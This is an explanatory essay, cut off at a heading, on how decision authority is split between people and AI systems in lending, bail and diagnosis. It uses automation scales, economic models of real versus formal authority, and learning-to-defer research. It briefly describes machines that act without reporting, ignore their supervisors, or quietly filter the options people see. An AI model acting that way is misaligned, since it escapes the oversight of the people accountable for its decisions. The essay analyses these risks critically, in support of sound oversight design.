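# Who should decide, people or machines, and how law and machine capability settle it

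## What does it mean for a machine to hold the authority to decide?

Decision authority is the power to make a choice that takes effect unless someone overturns it. Lenders, employers, benefits offices, hospitals and armed forces now use AI systems that score, recommend and sometimes choose and act. Authority can range from a person deciding alone to a machine deciding and acting alone, and engineers have tried to measure that range since the 1970s. Understanding machine authority also requires the work of economists, who explained, with ordinary firms in mind, why the person who signs a decision often does not control it.

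A bank can handle a woman's request for a €15,000 loan in five ways. In the first, a loan officer reads her payslips and account statements and decides himself. In the second, software calculates the probability that she will default, and the officer weighs that score with everything else in the file. In the third, the software recommends refusal, and nothing happens until the officer confirms. In the fourth, the software refuses, and the letter goes out the next morning unless an officer watching the queue stops it. In the fifth, the software refuses, the letter goes out at once, and nobody at the bank looks at the file.

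If the officer does nothing, the woman has no answer yet under the first three arrangements. Under the fourth she has a refusal, and under the fifth there is no officer whose inaction could matter. The machine therefore holds decision authority in the last two. In the fourth, an officer could have stopped the letter, but the machine still made the decision, just as a bank makes its own decisions even though a court can reverse them. The third arrangement is harder to classify because the officer decides on paper but may be confirming three hundred refusals a day.

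### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Nobody at the time could build a machine to do such work unaided, so they mapped the ground between manual control and full automation. Their table ran to three pages, with the person's functions in one column, the computer's in another and arrows between the two. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, print the condensed list that later writers usually cite, which has only the computer's side. In the loan officer's terms it comes to this:

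| Level | The computer | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives no help | decides and acts alone |
| 2 | lays out all the options | picks one |
| 3 | narrows the options to a few | picks from the shortlist |
| 4 | suggests one option | takes it or finds another |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion after approval | approves or declines |
| 6 | acts after a limited waiting time | can veto during the wait |
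| 7 | acts, then always reports | learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | acts, and reports only on request | has to ask |
| 9 | acts, and itself determines whether to report | may never learn of it |
| 10 | decides and acts, ignoring the officer | has no part |

The important break is between levels 5 and 6. If the officer does nothing, the decision is blocked at any level up to 5 but goes through from level 6 on. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in who is told about it later. Four of the bank's arrangements fit the list easily: the officer alone is level 1, the recommendation that waits for his click is level 5, the overnight queue is level 6, and the unseen refusal is somewhere from 7 to 10. The risk score has no obvious place because the list grades only options and actions, and a score is neither.

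*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. A bank's software may pull two years of transactions from a loan applicant's account and calculate a probability of default, so the first two stages are highly automated. The choice is not, because a loan officer makes it. Once the officer approves the loan, the software prints the contract and transfers the money, so the last stage is highly automated too. Another lender could have the opposite profile. A clerk interviews the applicant and types in the answers, a program returns a yes or no that binds the clerk, and the clerk writes the letter. A single number would put both lenders near the middle of the scale, even though only the first leaves the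 choice to a person.

Lawyers and soldiers tend to use just three terms. A human is in the loop when a person approves each decision, on the loop when a person supervises and can intervene, and out of the loop when no person takes part. Levels 2 to 5 keep the officer in the loop. Level 6 puts him on the loop, as does level 7 if he can still undo what the machine did. Level 10 puts him out of the loop. Levels 8 and 9 don't fit any of the terms well, because the officer can supervise very little if he has to ask what happened, as at level 8, or is told only when the software is set to tell him, as at level 9.

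The value of the middle position depends on how much time the person has to stop the computer. In the fuller wording of level 6 that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list allows a restricted time for a veto. They also noticed that the scheme has no "stop" function, although level 6 makes no sense without one. Staying attentive is also difficult. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in an American review of human-factors research, described a growing class of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do. The officer who watches the overnight queue has such a job.

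### Who signs and who decides

The officer with three hundred refusals to confirm has the right to say no. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide under law, contract or an organisation's rules formal authority. Real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever signs. Their examples involved company management rather than computers. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

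Information separates the two kinds of authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the figure at a cost. If the superior knows, she picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected gain is then

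*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − her cost of investigating.

A subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior is not. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is. Suppose the subordinate is a credit model that has a usable answer in 95 per cent of cases, and the superior is an officer who properly examines one file in five. The model then controls 76 per cent of the decisions (0.8 × 0.95), although the officer signs all of them.

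The model also explains why the officer looks at so few files. The superior keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − α*e*)·*B*, the value of being informed herself. With α at 0.9, a rise in *e* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that value by almost three-quarters, from 0.55*B* to 0.145*B*. So a supervisor has good reason to check a better machine less, even if she is neither lazy nor gullible. Aghion and Tirole derived similar effects from overload and urgency, since a superior with more subordinates spends less effort on each, and one with little time makes only a cursory check. A lender that buys software to process more files faster creates both conditions.

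The analogy holds only in part. Much of Aghion and Tirole's case for delegation rests on the idea that a subordinate with his own interests works harder when he expects to get his way, but being overruled does not make software perform worse. Their argument about information still applies, and α still matters to it because a system may optimise for something other than what the bank wants.

A machine can hold real authority even at the lower levels of the scale. Suppose a borrower has missed two payments, and a system gives the manager three options: raise the rate, call in the loan, or sell the debt. The manager chooses freely among them, so the table puts this at level 3. Yet the system had already made the choice that mattered to the borrower when it left out a longer repayment period. Johnson and colleagues raised this doubt about the ordering of the levels: if one party filters the options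 and the other cannot know what the original options were, it is unclear who holds the power.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extended the point to commercial language models. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argued that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the sign-off. He argued that the vendor matters too, because a company can change its prompts and workflow but not the training the vendor used to shape the model's values, which limits how far a recommendation will move. Park measured this limit by the distance between the model's default distribution of answers and the one the company needs. Moving a model to an even split takes a shift of 0.51 on his measure if it favours an option 90 per cent of the time, and 1.61 if it favours the option 99 per cent of the time. In experiments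 with 20 two-way business dilemmas, he compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after the vendor's value-shaping training. The trained version was much less able to reverse its recommendation when the circumstances gave good reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so, but this is weaker evidence about the cause because outsiders cannot examine those models before that training. All the results come from scenarios rather than from firms at work. They suggest that some of the authority a manager loses to a machine goes to the company that built it.

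Aghion and Tirole proposed judging from outside where real authority lies by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they noted that the count misses proposals subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. The count can also mislead when machines make the recommendations, because an officer who overrides two in a thousand may be supervising an excellent system or may not be reading them. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, suggested looking at the conditions of approval instead. Writing about laboratories where AI systems propose hypotheses and experiments, they held that approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it upward. Without those powers, they expected the checkpoint to become ceremonial. They also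 treated authority as specific to each action, so different parties may hold the rights to propose, approve and stop. For example, a reviewing program may find a fault in an experiment but have no power to halt it.

### The case against a single scale

Some human-factors researchers would drop the levels altogether. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, pointed out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A single scale combines the two, so a machine's place on it doesn't show whether the machine has more or less freedom than its abilities justify. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. Organisations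 also sometimes give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, which Bradshaw and colleagues called over-trust.

Bradshaw and colleagues' deeper objection is that automating one part of a job changes the rest, including what the people need to know and whether they still know it. The levels ignore this interdependence by suggesting that a designer can hand a piece of work to the machine and leave everything else as it was. Once the bank's software gathers the information, the officer stops interviewing applicants, and after a year or two he may lack the feel for a case that he needs to recognize a wrong score, which makes his formal veto less useful. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar view in 2012. Bradshaw and colleagues report that its members agreed unanimously that definitions of levels had no bearing on the real problems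 of military systems, and that they advised the department to abandon the debate.

This is a strong case against using the levels to plan systems or to measure power in an organisation, but a much weaker one against the use Sheridan and Verplank intended. Johnson and colleagues note that the title of their table confined it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later remarked with surprise that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. For one step, such as refusing a loan, the scale still identifies who must act before the decision takes effect and what happens if nobody does. A statute or contract can specify both. The scale works poorly for AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions with tools, because each action may sit at a different level. A level also doesn't predict how well the supervisor will supervise. In an exchange with David Kaber,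 another researcher in the field, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. Because the scale describes only formal authority over one decision at a time, evidence about real authority has to come from what the reviewer knew, how long he had, and what happened in the cases where he disagreed.

Several factors affect how much authority a machine holds, and they can conflict. A more capable machine tends to be given more authority, though the Mars rovers show that an organisation may withhold it where errors are expensive. Cost usually favours the machine too, since an officer's time is the most expensive part of a small loan. The law can rule out full machine authority by forbidding solely automated decisions, in which no person has a real influence on the outcome. Privacy rules can limit what a machine knows about an applicant by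 barring it from using her medical or location data, and a duty to explain a refusal may rule out a model that nobody at the bank can explain. Accountability has the least predictable effect. Only people answer for consequences, as Bradshaw and colleagues stress, so a bank has reason to put a person's name on the refusal, but it can do so without giving that person the time or information to decide anything.

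## How would authority be divided if only good decisions mattered?

A bank that cared only about the cost of its mistakes and of its officers' time could allot every case with a single comparison. Let *L* be the cost of an error and *c* the cost of having an officer review the file. Let *e_M* and *e_H* be the error rates of the machine and the human officer on that kind of case. A file left to the machine costs *e_M*·*L* on average, and a file sent to the officer costs *e_H*·*L* + *c*. The officer should decide when his total is lower, that is, when

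*e_M* − *e_H* > *c*/*L*.

Having the officer decide is worthwhile only if his lower error rate saves more than his time costs. If an error costs €1,000 and a review costs €20, his error rate has to be more than two percentage points below the machine's.

### Ten thousand loan applications

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications. 8,000 are easy, perhaps because the applicant has a salary and a long credit history. The machine errs in 2 per cent of these and loan officers err in 6 per cent. The other 2,000 are hard, and the machine errs in 15 per cent of them and officers in 8 per cent. These figures are invented, and real error rates are much harder to establish.

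| Who decides | Errors, easy files | Errors, hard files | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all | 160 | 300 | €460,000 | €0 | €460,000 |
| Officers decide all | 480 | 160 | €640,000 | €200,000 | €840,000 |
| Machine decides easy files, officers hard ones | 160 | 160 | €320,000 | €40,000 | €360,000 |

The machine makes errors in 4.6 per cent of all files and the officers in 6.4 per cent, so a lender that compared only these averages would let the machine decide every file. That would cost €100,000 more than deferral, in which the machine decides some files and passes the rest to a person. On the hard files, the officers' error rate is seven points lower, which saves €70 a file, so review is worthwhile at any price up to €70. On the easy files, review would lose money even if the officers worked for free, because they would add 320 errors.

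Under deferral, an officer who receives a hard file decides it without a recommendation from the machine. But the machine usually also chooses which files to pass on, based on its estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. That gives it some authority over every application, because officers never see the files it keeps.

### From declining to deferring

Engineers worked out half of this rule long before machines judged loans. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, an idea that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces back to his work of 1957. The system answers only when the probability of the most likely answer is above 1 minus the penalty for declining, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*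 (2020) gives an example with two possible answers in which the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the system answers only when one of them has a probability above 0.8. The exact probability above 0.8 doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so engineers can train such a system without estimating the probabilities exactly.

Chow's rule sets a price for declining a case but doesn't describe the person who takes it next. For the lender's hard files the price is €100, with €80 for the officer's expected errors and €20 for his time, so the machine should keep any file on which its chance of error is below 10 per cent. A single price would be right only if officers were equally good at all files. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version in which the price can vary from case to case.

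In "learning to defer", the machine also learns the expert's strengths from samples of his past decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier that gives answers and a rejector that selects whether the classifier or the expert should answer. They proved that if all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the best policy is to hand a case to the expert whenever he is at least as likely as the machine to be right. Adding a charge for his time gives the lender's rule. When the expert relies on information the machine does not have, such as data that privacy rules keep out of the model, the machine has to infer his strengths from the outcome alone.

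The model that works best beside a bank officer may be a poor model on its own. A bank can therefore go wrong by building the most accurate model it can and then adding a referral rule that compares the model's confidence with the officer's. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert judges the larger group perfectly and the classifier can only separate the answers with a straight line. Training the classifier on all the cases produces a line that fits neither group. Training it together with the referral rule can produce a line that fits the smaller group well, because the larger group can be left to the expert.

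These rules assume that an officer is as accurate on his hundredth file as on his first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that accounts for how much work the person has already done and keeps the share of cases referred to them between a lower and an upper limit. A limit also changes which files should go to the officers. If they can take only 1,000 of the 2,000 hard files, they should get the ones where they most outperform the machine. These may not be the files where the machine is least certain, since the officers may do no better on those.

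### Changing the costs

Errors cost less when the lender can correct them. Suppose the lender discovers four errors in five and corrects them for €100 each, while the fifth still costs €1,000. The average error then costs €280, and the advantage an officer needs over the machine to justify a review rises from 2 points to 7.1. Officers are only 7 points better on the hard files, so review costs more than it saves. The machine can decide every file, and the complaints desk can deal with the mistakes.

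When an error is irreversible, as with an unnecessary amputation or a strike on the wrong building, *L* is very large and *c*/*L* approaches zero. The price of review then hardly matters, and the case should go to whoever errs less often. A second opinion may also be worth paying for. A second officer who cuts the error rate on hard files from 8 to 7 per cent saves €10 a file if an error costs €1,000, but €1,000 a file if it costs €100,000. Waiting also becomes more valuable, because new evidence can still change a decision that hasn't been made.

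But irreversibility alone is not a reason to give a decision to a person. Officers make three times as many errors as the machine on the easy files, so higher stakes strengthen the case for leaving those files to the machine. Anyone who wants a person to make the most serious decisions therefore has to show that people make fewer errors than the machine in those cases, or that something other than the error rate matters.

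Wrong approvals and wrong refusals also tend to cost different amounts. A wrong approval loses the lender part of the loan, while a wrong refusal loses only the interest the loan would have earned. The lender must therefore compare expected costs instead of error rates, as Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows. Suppose a wrong approval costs €1,800 and a wrong refusal €200, and that in a hundred hard files the machine makes 14 wrong refusals and one wrong approval, while the officers make four of each. The machine's errors cost €4,600. The officers' errors cost €8,000, and their time another €2,000. The machine should now decide the hard files, although it makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

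Unequal error costs also change which files the machine should refer to a person. If a referral costs €100 and every error €1,000, the machine approves when the probability of default is below 10 per cent, refuses when it is above 90 per cent, and refers everything in between. If a wrong approval costs €1,800 and a wrong refusal €200, it approves below 5.6 per cent and refuses above 50 per cent. The machine can refuse people on much weaker evidence because a wrong refusal costs the lender so little.

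### When the machine misjudges itself

Deferral works only if the machine can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose the lender's machine still refers 2,000 files, but half are easy ones it misclassified as hard, and it decides 1,000 hard files itself. The 430 errors and €40,000 of review then cost €470,000 in total, which is more than letting the machine decide everything. Each hard file referred to an officer saves €50 after paying for the officer's time, and each easy one costs €60, so deferral is worthwhile only if more than 54 per cent of the referrals are hard files.

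Researchers call a system calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed using a separate threshold for each possible answer instead, so a lender could require more certainty to refuse a loan than to approve one. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes two reasons for declining to decide a case, which can call for different remedies. First, similar applicants may have repaid and defaulted about equally often, in which case a good model will report low confidence. Second, the training data may have contained hardly anyone like this applicant, in which case the model's reported confidence may be unfounded.

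Checking calibration in a working bank is difficult because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in fraud departments, where results arrive late and past decisions affect which results anyone sees. Its framework uses randomised audits and lets the machine decide only where both the score and the audit results available by then support automation, leaving all other cases to analysts.

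Human review can also hide a machine's weakness from the people who decide how much authority it gets. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking. If a machine is right in two-thirds of cases and reviewers correct 70 per cent of its errors, the finished work is right in 90 per cent of cases. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the machine needs less supervision. Azevedo therefore proposes basing a machine's authority on its uncorrected output. The evidence comes from formulas and simulations, but a lender can apply the idea by recording the machine's answers before anyone changes them.

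*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested deferral in an online experiment. Participants, paid partly for accuracy, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted its estimates to match the actual share of true statements. They first measured how often 1,501 people were right at each level of the machine's confidence, then used the results to calculate the best division of the work and tested it on new participants. The machine decided when its estimate was below 33 or above 69 per cent, and people judged the rest after seeing its estimate.

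Deferral produced 74.9 per cent correct answers, against 73.3 per cent for the machine alone and 68.9 per cent for people alone. The forecast was 75.1 per cent, so the method of calculating the division worked well. The gain was small, however, and Agarwal and colleagues counted only accuracy. By their measurements, people spent about 20 seconds per statement, averaged over all statements including those the machine decided, or roughly 20 minutes for each additional correct answer. In the August 2026 draft, they also estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of that year, the best design would still send people a substantial but much smaller share of the statements and would barely exceed the machine's accuracy. But checking encyclopedia facts is a hard test of lay people's judgement, and an officer who knows something about the applicant that isn't in the file might add more.

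### Authority as a reason to pay attention

The officer's error rate may also depend on whether he has the final say. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate to study this. In their version, an AI investigates in place of the superior, whom they call the principal. It finds her favourite option with probability *E*, and this takes no effort. The human employee finds out what the options are worth with probability *e*, which he can raise only by working harder. Both letters are now chances of success, not error rates. The principal first gives the final say to the AI or the employee, and the employee then chooses how hard to work. As before, the party with the final say accepts the other's proposal only if its own search has found nothing.

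With *B* again the worth of the principal's favourite to her and α*B* that of the employee's, she can expect

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* if the AI has authority, and

*e*·α·*B* + (1 − *e*)·*E·B* if the employee has it.

The value of *e* differs between the two lines. When the AI has authority, the employee's knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing, so the return on his effort is (1 − *E*)·*b*, where *b* is what he gains from his preferred option. When he has authority, knowledge also lets him replace the AI's choice with his own. The AI's choice would have given him β*b*, where β is at most 1, so the return on his effort is (1 − *E*β)·*b*. He therefore works at least as hard when he has authority. A better AI reduces his effort under both arrangements.

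Suppose the AI finds the answer half the time, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. In Athey and colleagues' simple illustrative model, the employee then finds the answer in 75 per cent of cases if he has authority and in 50 per cent if the AI does. The principal gets 0.80*B* from giving him authority and 0.725*B* from giving it to the AI. If he still found the answer in 75 per cent of cases under the AI, she would get 0.84*B* from giving the AI authority, so his loss of effort is the only reason to give him the final say in this example.

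The same figures show why a principal might not want a more reliable AI. If the AI has authority, every increase in *E* up to 0.44 makes her worse off, and it has to find the answer in 89 per cent of cases before she does better than with no AI. These thresholds are poor forecasts because the simple version assumes that an employee without an AI always finds the answer. The general result is that a better AI always helps her if the employee's interests are far enough from hers or if his effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality. Otherwise, she may gain by investing less in reliability.

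Athey and colleagues derive four kinds of AI from this. A "replacement" AI has authority and should be as good as possible. An "augmentation" AI advises a person who keeps authority, and is worth improving because the person keeps working. An "unreliable" AI has authority, but the principal deliberately leaves it worse than it could be so that people stay alert for cases it can't solve. An "antagonistic" AI advises a person with authority and favours options he dislikes, which gives him a reason to investigate for himself. Miller (2020) reports Athey's example of hiring managers who prefer candidates like themselves. An unbiased AI would push those managers to read every application so that they could argue for the candidates they want. The firm could let the AI overrule the managers, but then they would have little reason to read the applications.

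How much this matters depends on how strongly people's effort responds, and experiments have produced different results. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters either AI recommendations of differing quality or no recommendations. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants who saw the machine's estimate reduced their effort by only about a tenth, too little to justify hiding the estimate from them. In both experiments people made the final decision on every case they saw, so the results are evidence about whether a better AI makes people lazier, but not about whether taking away their authority does too.

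A principal could pay the reviewer to be attentive instead of giving him authority. This becomes expensive, because the effort of overriding the machine can outweigh the small gain in accuracy, as *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) calculates the payment needed. If the machine errs with probability *p* and the reviewer catches a share *q* of its errors, the final accuracy is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*). The reviewer's care makes a difference only when the machine errs, so a fixed bonus for each correct decision has to grow in proportion to 1/*p* to keep him equally careful. If the machine's error rate falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the bonus has to be ten times as large. The paper proves that more elaborate ways of paying for accuracy also become more expensive without limit as *p* approaches zero.

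The proposed solution is to plant errors. The employer makes the machine give a wrong answer in a small, random share of cases and pays a bonus to reviewers who correct it. The reviewer's incentive then depends on how often the employer plants an error and how large the bonus is, so it remains even when the machine almost never errs by itself. An employer who can do this has less reason to buy a worse machine or give up authority. But the planted errors have to look like natural ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and ignore everything else. In lending, someone also has to make sure no real applicant receives the planted answer.

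### Who pays, who can object, and what fails together

The expected-cost rule does not specify whose losses belong in *L*. With a wrong approval at €1,800 and a wrong refusal at €200, the lender should leave the hard files to the machine. An applicant might reverse those figures, because she can lose a home or a business if she is refused. With the same error rates, the machine's errors in a hundred hard files would then cost €25,400, against €10,000 for the officers with their time included, so the officers should decide. A lender that counts only its own losses will therefore give the machine more authority than its applicants would choose.

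Under the rule, being able to contest a decision matters only because corrections save money. Earlier, the lender found and corrected four in five errors, which made it cheaper to let the machine decide everything. The lender can correct that many only if applicants learn that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to complain. A wrong refusal that nobody challenges may never be recorded as an error, so a lender that makes complaining difficult can seem to have an accurate machine. Explaining a refusal or hearing an objection also counts for nothing under the rule unless the outcome changes.

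Average costs also don't show whether errors happen separately or all at once. One machine might have a 1 per cent chance of erring on each of the 10,000 files, independently of the others. Another might be perfect except for a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes every answer wrong. Both have an expected 100 errors, worth €100,000, but with the second machine the lender usually loses nothing and occasionally loses €10 million. Officers make mistakes too, but a hundred officers are unlikely to start making the same mistake at the same time. If several lenders buy the same system, they may all refuse an applicant it misjudges.

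Agarwal and colleagues assume that cases are independent when they calculate the best division of work, which is reasonable for unrelated statements from an encyclopedia. In Azevedo's simulations of systems in which several components rely on one source, the quality of the combined result fell by 29 per cent when that source failed. Deferral offers little protection against such a fault if the machine's confidence stays high, because it will not refer the affected files. A lender might notice the fault if it also sends officers a random sample of the files the machine would have kept.

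## How good are machines at complex decisions, and how is that known?

The error rates in the lending example are hypothetical. To measure real ones, researchers have to give a machine and experts the same cases and then establish who was right, which is often the harder step. They have studied this closely in bail decisions, where a judge has to predict what an arrested person will do if released.

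### Bail and the missing outcomes

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on past bail cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. They estimated that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in their review of such studies in *Man and Machine*. Violent crime also fell in the simulation, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

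A court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge releases him, a difficulty researchers call the selective-labels problem. Suppose a hundred defendants have identical records on paper. A judge releases 60 of them, and six don't come back to court. The 40 in jail may have been riskier than the 60 released, because the judge saw them and may have jailed them for something that never reached the database, such as a gang tattoo. If so, assuming that one in ten of the 40 would also have failed to appear makes a model that would have released them look safer than it is.

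Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 12 fail to appear. Because the cases were assigned by chance, the two judges' defendants should be alike. The model then selects for jail the ten with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten were among the 14 who failed to appear, only eight failures remain among the 80 people still released. That is four fewer than under the strict judge, with the same number of people jailed. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 90.

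The method doesn't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume how much information the judges had that the model lacked, and they repeated the simulation under different assumptions. The estimates are still hypothetical because the model never decided a real case.

The judges also may not have been trying to predict the same thing as the model. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may be concerned about something else, which economists call an omitted payoff. Bail suits this kind of research because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In sentencing, judges also weigh punishment and deterrence, so a decision is much weaker evidence of what the judge predicted.

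The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Such a model can outperform a judge because it follows the judge's habits without the day-to-day inconsistency.

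Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that he found at least a fifth of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing the judges' decisions with a machine's was an improvement where those mistakes occurred, but replacing all of them was an improvement only under some views of how to weigh jailing against crime. This supports giving a machine part of the work, as under deferral, more than giving it every case.

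### A court where the judge did better

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a result less favorable to the machine. It uses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first-arrest cases, in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature, with no money deposited. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American courts compute from a defendant's age and criminal history, and the recommendation based on it.

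No court let the score decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out how it would have done. In the half where the judge didn't see the score, the two compared like this:

| | Score recommends signature release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge orders signature release | 510 | 195 |
| Judge orders cash bail | 89 | 149 |

Where the judge and the score agreed, they were right or wrong together, so those 659 cases can't show which was better. In the 195 cases where only the score wanted cash bail, the judge released the person, so the outcome is known. The uncertainty comes from the 89 cases in the lower left, because nobody knows how those people would have behaved after signature release. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the score's performance under the best and worst possibilities for such cases, then used the other half of the experiment to narrow the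 range. Their method doesn't assume anything about what the judge noticed in the courtroom.

Following the score would have led to unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants, and the score was not clearly better at identifying people who would go on to offend or fail to appear. Its total error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher than the judge's. As with the lender, the choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. If an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed failure to appear, the judge is the better choice. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and they didn't favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

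Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. They used interim data from one county and presented the results as an illustration of their method, so the finding is provisional. Llama 3 is also long out of date as a measure of what language models can do.

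The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different kinds of algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues' model learned complicated patterns from the records of the courts where they tested it. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors, with weights that seem to come from a simple statistical formula, rounded to make scoring easier. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk instruments in use are of this older type. They cite a review of six used before trial. Given one defendant who goes on to offend or abscond and one who does not, those instruments rate the first as riskier between 64 and 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Whether algorithms do better than judges at bail decisions therefore depends a good deal on which algorithm and which judges are compared.

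How machines compare with people also depends on what information researchers give the people. In one laboratory study, volunteers with no legal training predicted reoffending surprisingly well compared with a commercial risk tool. But unlike judges, they were told after every case whether they were right. People did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. Laboratory volunteers also received a short list of relevant facts, whereas judges have to find those facts among police reports, victim statements and lawyers' speeches.

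### Doctors without their books

The same problem affects the most striking results in medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Each starts with a few lines about the patient. The doctor or the machine then asks questions and orders tests, at a price, before naming the disease. In Microsoft's system, a language model plays several doctors who debate the case. The system got 80 per cent of cases right when it ran on OpenAI's o3 model, and 85.5 per cent in its most accurate setting. Experienced physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20 per cent.

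The physicians had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. They were also generalists, who in practice would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. So the test compared a machine trained on much of the medical literature with what a doctor could remember, and it didn't measure how the machine compares with a hospital.

The cases also favoured the machine because journals choose puzzling ones that somebody eventually solved. Most people who see a doctor have something common or nothing much wrong. A test made up of rare diseases can't show how often a system would send a healthy person for a biopsy. A doctor who rarely suspects an exotic disease will do badly on such a test but may serve her ordinary patients well.

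*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) addressed part of this objection by using the records of randomly chosen emergency patients at a Boston hospital. An OpenAI model and two senior physicians proposed diagnoses from what the file contained at triage, after the first examination and on admission. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing whose they were. The model scored higher than both physicians at each point, with its clearest lead at triage, when the file contained the least information. This is much better evidence than puzzles from a journal, but the model and the physicians all worked from text that someone at the bedside had already written. Diagnosis is also only one part of deciding how to treat a patient, and a system licensed to act on its own diagnosis would have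 to do the other parts well too.

### When nobody agrees on the answer

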